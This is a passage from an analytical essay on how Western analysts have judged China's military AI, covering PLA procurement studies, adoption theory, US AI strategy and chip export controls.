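In the same month, three CSET researchers published *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study of what the PLA was buying. They collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had issued between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 possible AI contracts. The researchers removed 180 that had no clear connection with AI, such as orders for automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

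About a third of them (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 concerned intelligence and surveillance, 38 maintenance and logistics, and 29 information and electronic warfare. The researchers identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. Only 8 percent of the suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists.

Fedasiuk and colleagues' best-known finding was that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Only 205 of the contracts listed a price, and these averaged $240,000 and totalled about $49 million. The $1.6 billion is 1.9 percent of the PLA's equipment budget of roughly $86 billion, so they appear to have assumed that AI's share of spending matched its share of contracts. They regarded the estimate as a minimum because the largest programmes are probably secret and research funding is not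 included. The PLA had classified about a quarter of the notices they collected.

They also judged that China's spending was "likely on par" with America's, which is more doubtful. They estimated that China spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. For the United States in 2020, they cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Because their Chinese count includes many drones, it is fairer to compare it with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The United States therefore probably spent more, although secret programmes on either side could change the result.

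News outlets emphasised different parts of the study. According to CSET notices, the South China Morning Post reported that China "could be investing more" than the United States, and National Defense Magazine used the phrase "extraordinary progress". Breaking Defense introduced an article by Fedasiuk (2021) by saying that the records might reveal "a couple strategic weaknesses". The study's summary uses "extraordinary progress" specifically for progress in procuring AI, and it also says that AI was a small fraction of what the PLA bought.

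### Doubts after the chip controls and ChatGPT

Opinion turned towards scepticism in autumn 2022. In October the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which no Chinese company was ready to match. If China's best laboratories were short of chips and behind in language models, the PLA seemed likely to fall behind too.

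The main studies from this period were sceptical, though for other reasons. Lee judged in 2023 that the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI and was working through the reforms it needed to use existing AI well. The Chinese complaints that Bresnick catalogued in 2024 came from articles published between 2020 and 2022, most of which predate the chip controls and ChatGPT. The events of late 2022 made American readers more receptive to scepticism that had already appeared in Chinese journals.

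The chip controls could also slow the PLA's use of large models while having much less effect on missile seekers. Training a leading language model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, but a drone that recognises ships may need only one modest processor. Allen had pointed out in the CNAS report that Google made its first specialised AI chip with an older manufacturing process that was already widely available in China.

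Alarm persisted in these years. In October 2023, the American Security Project's *Code War* described a "whole-of-government plan to militarize American technology" and complained that leading American companies had increased their research partnerships in Beijing.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", the same comparison Chinese advisers had made after AlphaGo. China specialists turned their attention to DeepSeek just as quickly. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* lists several articles from the first quarter of 2025 on DeepSeek's government support, its possible use of illegally imported chips and the security of its users' data.

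In February, the arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. It ran on DeepSeek's technology, and Party officials presented it as an early example of how China would use AI to catch up with the United States, according to The Japan Times.

R1 did refute one sceptical argument, that the chip controls would keep Chinese language models far behind. It had no bearing on the complaints Bresnick catalogued, such as data kept on paper and a lack of testing standards. The P60 is only slightly better evidence about the PLA, since a manufacturer's launch cannot show whether any unit has bought the vehicle or how well it works in mud or under jamming.

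### Two verdicts in spring 2026

On 2 March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. It opens with the uncrewed vehicles and aircraft in Beijing's military parade of September 2025, but its main evidence is thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. The PLA sought drone swarms, tools to detect cyberattacks, algorithms for targeting satellites and software for faking video. Many requests had short deadlines, which suggested to the three researchers that the PLA was running cheap experiments in quick succession and would learn even from those that failed. They concluded that the PLA "is delivering", and urged Washington to build prototypes faster and work more closely with its leading AI companies.

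On 7 April 2026, Military Times published *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*, which Defense News also ran. It followed news that the Chinese navy was adding an algorithm to the frigate Qinzhou to cover blind spots in its air defences. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said Chinese academic writing openly acknowledges that China cannot close the overall gap for now. Yi added that the PLA lacks the operational data American forces have gathered over decades of war, and that its centralised command is ill-suited to the quick local decisions AI is supposed to support. The article also cites a study from West Point's Modern War Institute that gives the United States a "commanding" lead. The study counts more than 4,000 American data centres and some 400 in China, but these are counts of buildings, most of which have nothing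 to do with either military.

The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also say that the United States is ahead in computing power, skilled people and operational experience, and that the PLA lacks combat data. They fear that the gap will stay narrow, not that China is about to pull ahead. Military Times quotes a Taiwanese scholar, Chen Yi-fan, who thinks China may already lead in drone swarms. One article is mainly about how fast the PLA is moving and the other about where it stands now. Both may be right, since a force can be well behind and improving quickly.

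### Alternation or coexistence

Bresnick wrote the 2024 catalogue of obstacles, co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article, and is quoted in *Military Times* as saying that Chinese officials want to surpass the United States but fear AI could produce information that contradicts the Party. These positions are consistent, since an army can have serious problems and a large programme to overcome them. Kania, Allen and Fedasiuk had also supplied evidence to both sides, so the alternation is not simply a matter of these analysts changing their minds every two years.

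Contrary views were also in print during every phase.

| Period | Louder view | What set it off | Contrary evidence or opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Alarm | AlphaGo, China's AI plan | Ding's index |
| 2019–2021 | Alarm | The commission's report, Chaillan | Mulchandani, and the small share of AI in PLA contracts |
| Late 2022–2024 | Doubt | Chip controls, ChatGPT | American Security Project |
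| 2025 | Alarm | DeepSeek | Takagi's review of the dangers PLA writers describe |
| Spring 2026 | Both | Procurement requests, a frigate upgrade | Each article contains some of the other's case |

The alternation between alarm and scepticism seems to reflect mainly which of two camps was in the headlines, and many of the best researchers belong to neither. The evidence for this, however, is a small selection of prominent texts. Showing that alarm was more common in 2021 than in 2023 would require coding a large sample of articles by tone.

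Until 2026, the main triggers for these shifts came from outside the PLA. AlphaGo was a British laboratory's program, the AI plan was mainly economic, Chaillan was complaining about the Pentagon, and ChatGPT and R1 were commercial products. The PLA's programme changed gradually. It was funding swarm research in 2017, buying swarm components in 2020 and testing larger swarms in 2026. Anyone who judged the programme by news about civilian AI would have changed their opinion sharply in both directions while learning little about it.

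### From intention to effect in combat

Alarmed and sceptical analysts can use the same evidence because most of it concerns the early stages of a long process. A military usually says that it wants a capability and then pays someone to develop a prototype, though a company may build one before it has a buyer. Once the prototype works, a unit has to receive the finished system and its crews have to learn to use it under realistic conditions before it can affect a battle.

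| Step | Typical public evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Speeches, plans, journal articles | Whether anyone will pay |
| Purchase | Requests and contract awards | Whether the product works |
| Prototype | Tests, air shows, parades | Whether it works outside a planned display |
| Fielded unit | A named unit with equipment and spares | Whether the crews can use it |
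| Trained use | Repeated exercises against an opponent who resists | Whether it works against a real enemy |
| Effect in combat | Results in a war | Whether the enemy will adapt |

In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised some 200 drones. The intention behind the test is clear. A CETC engineer predicted in 2017 that swarms would "change the rules of the game", and Kania found an exhibit in China's Military Museum that showed a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier.

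There is also evidence of purchases, though none is directly linked to the drones shown on television. In October 2020 the PLA's ground force placed a $900,000 order to "construct drone swarm targets", according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. The wording is ambiguous and could describe practice targets for gunners learning to shoot swarms down.

If the footage was genuine, the broadcast is evidence of a prototype. The number of drones is less important, since a private company had already flown 1,000 at an air show in Guangzhou in 2017. Supervision by one soldier is more interesting, but its importance depends on how autonomously the drones operated and how often the soldier had to intervene.

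There is no evidence for the steps after that. An institution under the PLA carried out the test, and the broadcast did not show that a combat brigade owned the drones. There is also no public evidence that ordinary soldiers have flown them at night, in bad weather and against jamming. No Chinese swarm has fought in a war.

Alarmed readers tend to treat a prototype as a trained force. In Military Times, Chen supports the claim that China leads in swarms by noting that it already has drone carriers in service. That shows the navy has the ships, but not that their crews can launch a swarm and control it in battle. Each of these further steps lowers the odds that a working prototype will matter in a war. If, to use invented but generous numbers, the prototype has a 70 percent chance of reaching a unit, the unit has a 70 percent chance of learning to use it well, and a trained unit has a 70 percent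 chance of getting past the enemy's defences, the overall chance is only about 34 percent.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability. How much a lack of evidence matters depends on how likely the PLA would be to reveal the capability if it had it. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the PLA has an operational swarm unit, and a year passes with no sign of one. If there was a 90 percent chance that the PLA would have shown off such a unit by then, the probability that it has one falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If that chance was only 30 percent, the probability falls only to about 41 percent.

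Although the PLA "prefers to keep a close hold over its actual, technical capabilities", as CSET puts it, it also likes to parade new hardware, so silence about a whole class of equipment is fairly informative after a few years. Silence about how well crews use the equipment is much less informative, because good training is harder to show in a parade and an army has reason to hide it.

### How the old forecasts have done

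Some of these texts made predictions that can now be checked, at least in part.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kania, 2017: the PLA was unlikely to move "imminently" to full autonomy | No date | Has held up so far |
| Ding, 2018: catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, if it happened at all | No date | Has held up so far |
| Zeng Yi of Norinco, 2018: lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace | 2025 | Depends on the definition |
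| Allen, 2019: China would gain a defensible advantage in many AI markets and narrow the gap in many kinds of chip | 2024 | Partly right |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021: China could become the world leader in AI | About 2031 | Open, with China still behind |
| Chaillan, 2021: the United States would have no chance against China | 2036–2041 | Open, but "already over" was wrong |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2021: the PLA would keep investing in AI to disrupt American information systems and weaken the US advantage under water | 2026–2031 | It has kept investing, with unknown results |

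Zeng made the prediction in a speech that Allen heard in Beijing. A few months earlier, China had supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that Allen's CNAS report called such a ban useless. Zeng was wrong by that definition, which almost no weapon would meet, but may have been close to right by a looser one that includes drones that choose their own targets while a human watches.

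Allen allowed for the possibility that America would change its policy to improve competitiveness or that China would have an economic crisis, but did not foresee export controls on the scale of 2022. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had hoped to reach 7-nanometre manufacturing in the early 2020s and did so by 2023. But the controls still limit China's access to advanced AI hardware, as Military Times notes, which also supports Ding's doubts about hardware. Ding's estimate that China had about half of America's AI capability is less useful now as a guide to the competition, because the best Chinese models trail the American ones by months.

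On civilian AI, alarmed writers correctly expected China to get close, but they were wrong when they said it had already won. The sceptics were right about chips but often overestimated how much a chip shortage would hold back Chinese models. They also made fewer predictions with dates. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reports Ding's view that anxiety about China's plans "may be overblown", which no event could prove wrong.

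None of this settles which camp has been right about the PLA, because the forecasts concern national leadership, markets, chips, investment or a whole class of weapon, not precisely what a particular Chinese unit would be able to do. A more useful forecast would name a step and a date, for example that by the end of 2028 two PLA combat brigades will have held exercises in which ordinary soldiers controlled armed swarms under jamming. Satellite images, unit newspapers and state television could provide evidence for or against that, and both camps would have to state in advance how much evidence they expected to see.

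## Analysing adoption instead of technological lead

Analysts who start from adoption argue that a new model gives a military no advantage until ordinary units can use it, and that getting it to those units takes far longer than the gap between the leading laboratories. The Cipher Brief puts that gap at months, and the time armed forces need to absorb AI at years. A forecast that two Chinese brigades will exercise with armed swarms by 2028, for example, is about adoption, because it could come true whichever country had the best swarm software that year.

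### Money and organisation

The best-known theory of military adoption is political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a military needs both the money to buy or build a new technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Expensive innovations tend to stay with rich states, while cheap but disruptive ones can hurt the leading powers, whose senior officers built their careers on the old methods.

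The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at operating battleships, and at first it wanted the carrier's aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own. Even after everyone understood this, carriers remained so hard to operate that the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

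Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Some uses of AI require little organisational change. Software that sorts drone footage, which the Pentagon's Project Maven aimed to provide, threatens no senior officer's standing. Swarms that replace crewed aircraft would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force. Horowitz sees the US Navy's choice of the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed jets, over a stealthy armed drone as a warning sign.

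Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used age as a proxy for it in terrorist groups, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for diplomacy and security scholars, replied that size was a better measure. Neither measure helps much in comparing the American and Chinese armed forces, because both are old and very large. Horowitz also concedes that arguments based on organisational culture can become circular, since it may be impossible to tell whether a military can adopt something until it has tried.

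### The precedent of electricity

Horowitz compares AI with electricity, and *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) builds a theory on that comparison. It starts from what economists call general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many uses and need changes in other technologies before they bring much benefit. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. In the United States, that took until the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos.

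Armed forces were no quicker. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. People at the time also misjudged what electricity would do in war. Magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy armies, while Rear Admiral B. A. Fiske, who did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

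Ding and Dafoe also argue that militaries gain more from such a technology if they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

This conflicts with one of Horowitz's scenarios, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between militaries. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having a technology. Ding and Dafoe would not count a navy as having electric power because it had bought a single dynamo. Chinese models now follow American ones within months, as Horowitz's scenario suggests, but one military could still take years longer than the other to reorganise around them.

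Electricity is only one case, and software is easier to install than wiring was. A navy had to install generators and cables ship by ship, whereas a defence ministry can give its staff a chatbot on the computers they already have. Redesigning a command post around the chatbot may still take as long as redesigning a factory.

### What an adoption analyst measures

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) proposes tracking time to first use, time to update, rollback time and spread between parts of the force. An analysis of adoption should also cover users, data and testing.

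| Measure | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | How long after a working prototype does a unit use the system for a real task? | A showcase unit may get it years before the rest |
| Time to update | How soon does a better version reach units that have the old one? | Updates may arrive faster than anyone can test them |
| Rollback time | How quickly can a unit return to the old version? | A fast rollback is little use if nobody notices the fault |
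| Trained users | How many people can use the system and tell when it is wrong? | Log-ins count the curious along with the competent |
| Data access | Can developers and units get the records they need? | A catalogue may list data that nobody can use |
| Testing capacity | Are there enough ranges and staff for realistic tests? | Easy tests produce good results |
| Spread | How many units use the system after the first? | Some may own it and leave it in storage |

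A force with a worse model can end up better equipped if it gets that model into use sooner. Suppose two armies start programmes in January 2027. The first takes the best model in the world and needs four years to get it into its brigades, so they have it in January 2031. The second takes a model that is a year older but needs only two years, so its brigades have it in January 2029. For the two years in between, only the second army's brigades have a model.

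If neither army updates its model, the first has the better one from January 2031. If both keep replacing their models and their delays stay the same, the first army's brigades will always have technology four years behind the world's best. The second army's laboratories are a year behind and it takes two years to field a model, so its brigades will be three years behind the world's best, a year ahead of the first army's.

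Faster progress in AI would not help the first army, because it would increase the disadvantage from a year's lag in the laboratory and from a year's delay in fielding by the same amount. The first army could benefit, however, if only the newer model can do an essential task. A two-year head start with the older model is worth little if that model cannot tell a submarine from a whale and the newer one can. The second army may also have saved time by skipping tests, and its brigades might discover that only in a war.

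### What Chinese contracts show

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) provide some of the best public evidence on Chinese adoption in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Keyword lists and an OpenAI model each sorted the notices, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, and classes companies that do not report state ownership as "nontraditional vendors".

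| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average where a price is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

*The first two figures for state-owned firms are calculations from the study's other numbers.*

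Among these 338 suppliers, state firms won roughly a quarter of the contracts but about 63 percent of the disclosed value, while nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts and 26 percent of the value. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, so the PLA seems to have the kind of link to civilian industry that Ding and Dafoe consider an advantage.

In at least one case, there is evidence that the PLA has used what it bought. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Tengden is only relatively "nontraditional", though, since its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional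 governments have invested heavily in the company.

The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That suggests growing demand, but one year-on-year comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

The awards leave most questions about adoption open. They exclude classified purchases, and more than a quarter of them list no price. The label "AI-related" is broad enough to cover virtual reality, data processing and hardware that might run AI. Contracts with a listed price averaged about $256,000, enough to buy a prototype or a piece of software but not to re-equip many brigades. An award also does not show that any unit uses the product. Requests for proposals, the subject of Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List*, are a better guide to what the PLA wants the products to do.

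In Horowitz's terms, the awards provide evidence about money but very little about organisation. Yet many of the problems PLA authors describe are organisational, such as data kept on paper and officers who struggle to make their own decisions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites the same 2,857 awards as evidence of a "whole-of-nation diffusion model" that pushes AI into the force at scale. The awards show that many suppliers sell to the PLA, but not that their products have spread between units.

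### "Speed wins"

The United States has made fast adoption official policy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for uses ranging from planning campaigns to striking targets. A third, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.

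Each project has one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. Each had six months to produce a first demonstration with its intended users. Every service, command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow quickly.

Much of the strategy addresses the obstacles that adoption theory would predict. Offices must list the data they hold, and any office that refuses a data request from the department's digital and AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. The department should deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and will treat this as a main criterion when buying them. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as a lesser danger than moving too slowly.

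The exception for laws matters because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 contains binding provisions that the board cannot waive. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, compares these provisions with the 30-day target. Past experience is also discouraging. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the third such strategy in four years and notes that the order to share data repeats a four-year-old goal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects enforcement to be the hardest part, because offices that lose control of their data or approval procedures have reasons to resist.

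Evidence of results needs the same careful reading as Chinese contracts. GenAI.mil has the widest reach, but it launched the month before the strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and giving three million people access does not show how many of them work better. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under the January memo, shows that a service responded with a plan. First demonstrations were due in July 2026, and a project that met that deadline had taken only the early step of putting a prototype in front of its first users.

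The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the strategy's aims can conflict. The memo tells officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had been the first company to deploy leading models on classified government networks, but it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, The Cipher Brief reports. The designation made it harder for the Pentagon to buy from one of the three leading developers, even though it wants the newest models within 30 days.

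Unreliable connectivity is another obstacle to adoption. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops gain nothing from a monthly update if an enemy has cut their connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which is meant to produce AI that works with poor communications, but the project was still at an early stage in mid-2026.

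Measuring speed may also distort what people do. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth gave the digital office 30 days to define measures of "deployment velocity", and the memo says that figures on usage and mission impact will largely decide future funding. Scharre described a Soviet precedent in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to predict a surprise American attack. The KGB judged its agents on how much information they supplied, so the agents filled the system with bogus data. A project manager who needs high usage figures could similarly inflate them.

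### Chip controls as a test case

The test of American limits on chip exports to China depends on the framing. On the race view, the controls work if they keep Chinese models behind American ones. An analyst of adoption asks whether they delay PLA units in getting usable systems, and there are good arguments on both sides of that question.

There is a case that American restrictions do little to slow the PLA's adoption of AI. Many of the PLA's AI contracts are small, and software for a drone may need only a modest processor. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than training it. The PLA can also download open-weight models that others have trained, and has already looked for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen. In CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies in the contracts reflects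 "our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". Most of the universities and nontraditional vendors in the contract study are not under American sanctions.

The opposing case is that Chinese companies still need advanced chips to train the open models, and if Ding and Dafoe are right, a weaker civilian industry will eventually mean a weaker military. Wide adoption also requires computing power beyond that used for training. A trial with a hundred staff officers can run on a few servers, but a force of two million that used language models all day would need a great many chips, especially if the models reason at length before answering.

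Chinese laboratories could get around the controls by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. An American rule of November 2026 targets this remote access. If it works, Chinese developers may have to release new models less often.

Suppose the PLA relied on one Chinese laboratory's open models, and losing remote access lengthened the time between releases from six months to a year. The newest model that PLA developers could start from would then be six months old on average instead of three, a minor difference if fielding takes two years. A lasting slowdown would matter more. If Chinese models improved at 80 percent of the American pace, the gap would widen by about two and a half months a year, or by a year over five years.

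Chip controls are therefore unlikely to have much effect on what the PLA can field by 2028, but they could matter a good deal in the 2030s. This is hard to check against experience because neither government has been consistent. By mid-2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any, because Beijing was steering them towards domestic suppliers. Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now in return for a stronger chip industry later.

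### Whether adoption is the race with a new measure

Asking who adopts AI fastest can still be a form of the race framing. Hegseth's memo calls adoption rates "decisive variables" and uses the phrase "AI arms race". The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes China's progress as an "adoption contest" and hopes the United States can "leapfrog" its rival. Both change what counts as being ahead, but they still assume a single contest with a leader. The title of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* refers to several contests instead of one, but still describes them as races.

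Scharre says that finding the best way to use a technology usually matters more than getting it first, although the written summary of his interview uses the phrase "adoption competition", which sounds like another race. Horowitz's example of aircraft carriers supports Scharre's point. Britain had the technology first but used carriers to help battleships aim, and a ranking by speed could still have put the Royal Navy in the lead. In 1940 Britain and France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany had worked out a better way to fight with them. Measures of how fast each army had acquired its equipment would not have shown this.

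Adoption can also be studied in one military without comparing it with a rival. The US Navy was slow to adopt radio because of a dispute over authority, and knowing how fast the British were moving would not have resolved it. Most remedies for slow adoption, such as training, realistic tests and usable data, would be worth having even if China had no AI programme, and none of them requires holding China back. An adoption analyst can also count withdrawing a system as a success. If a unit finds that its new targeting software fails in fog and returns to the old version within an hour, its procedures have worked, even though this would count as a setback in a race.

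None of these measures covers what a system is used for. A brigade could use a system every day and update it every month, even if the problem it solves would hardly matter in a war over Taiwan.

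## Starting from the military problems China wants AI to solve

Whether a system would matter in a war depends on the job its users need done. Some analysts of the PLA therefore begin with a military problem, such as an American submarine that Chinese sonar operators cannot hear or a brigade commander whom headquarters does not trust to act alone. They treat AI as one possible part of the solution.

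### The method in steps

The approach has no handbook, but an analyst can follow it in five steps:

1. Name a problem that the PLA itself recognises in its regulations, newspapers or journals.
2. Work out which part of the problem AI could ease.
3. Look for purchases, contests and exercises that match.
4. Ask what would still be missing if the AI worked perfectly.
5. Choose a response aimed at that remaining bottleneck.

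Starting from the PLA's own complaints makes it harder for foreign analysts to attribute their own worries to the PLA. Asking which problems would remain even with perfect software helps analysts avoid mistaking a good algorithm for a finished capability. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, is the richest public source on PLA purchases.

### What the PLA asked for

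For the *Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keyword lists and an OpenAI model, as CSET had done for its study of contract awards. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including anything that might involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data, and excluding only medical systems.

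The same model translated each request into English and extracted the main details. The researchers checked a subset of its work, read a large share of the requests themselves and consulted the original Chinese for those they analysed. They concentrated on C5ISRT, the Pentagon's term for command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. These functions cover most of what a force does between detecting a target and striking it. The researchers left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips, satellites and training to later papers.

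| Area | Examples of what the PLA requested |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts of social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data; control of more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles |
| Targeting on land | Recognition of camouflaged soldiers; software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter |
| The sea | Recognition of submarines from sonar; 3D images of small underwater objects; forecasts of currents, waves and fog |
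| Space | Calculation of satellites' orbits; prediction of what a satellite carries |
| Psychological operations | A deepfake system drawing on material in at least ten languages; a simulator of how information spreads through online networks |
| Surveillance | A security system with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones; storage for five million faces |
| Communications and cyber | Detection and jamming of satellite signals; decoy networks that lure intruders |

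Many requests gave the winning bidder only three to six months to finish. Most budgets were small, and none of the documents sought a major weapon system, as one would expect if the PLA were running cheap experiments. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies, although the PLA made exceptions, such as asking for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

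Some of the requests have little to do with fighting the United States. One unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Another wanted to score people by the number and severity of the dangerous websites they had registered on, apparently to find people whose gambling debts or online loans might expose them to blackmail. A third asked for a language model to monitor for early signs of an epidemic.

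The collection has no classified documents, and CSET did not count requests by task because many were too vague or involved several tasks. It reports a "persistent focus" on the sea, but readers cannot tell whether that means 200 requests or 2,000. The originals are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

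It is also not always clear what a request was for. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor is meant to detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI in it. Probasco and colleagues say they included such doubtful cases, so some of the breadth they found comes from their inclusion rules. The documents do show that PLA units described these needs and sought bidders to meet them.

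### Command

The PLA has complained about its commanders for years, in the "five incapables" and elsewhere. Blasko (2019), a retired US Army officer, told a congressional commission that such self-criticism had grown in scope and frequency under Xi and cast doubt on the leadership's confidence in beating a modern enemy. Chan reported in *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war* that PLA Daily had said in an editorial that "peace disease" was found in every corner of the force.

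The CSIS report *Peace Disease* takes its title from this complaint. Jones and colleagues interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They concluded that the PLA could struggle in wartime with command, long-distance logistics, undersea warfare, joint operations, targets that planners did not choose in advance, and corruption. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese studies describe heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style", and that one mistake can end a career. It also reports that the purges have removed experienced officers and left weaker ones who show less initiative and rely more on decisions from above.

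Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses to balance a literature that they think dwells on Chinese strengths, and they interviewed people from countries that may have to fight the PLA. They also say that any military, including the American one, would face serious trouble in a war between major powers. Their findings on command still deserve some confidence, because Chinese official media make similar complaints.

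AI could ease part of this, since it can sort reports that would overwhelm a staff, suggest options an inexperienced officer might miss, and run simulated battles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes war-gaming platforms and predictive models as China's substitute for combat experience. Simulations can give officers practice, but the simulated enemy behaves as the designers expect.

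The *Wish List* supports this, as it shows the PLA asking for help with planning whole campaigns and for software that would combine intelligence from several sources according to a target's location. Clay's *The PLA's AI Competitions* describes a 2020 contest in which teams trained AI to plan an attack on an enemy-held island, which Clay takes to mean Taiwan. Each side had close to a hundred simulated units, including bombers, destroyers and ground radars, and the attacker aimed to knock out two command posts. But this is evidence of research rather than of systems in use. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, an American research organisation that studies Asia, places AI-enabled command on a "distant" horizon and says that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

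Even if the software worked perfectly, someone would still need the authority to act on its output. Some PLA researchers favour mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, notes that PLA doctrine prescribes this model, but Xi's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline work against it.

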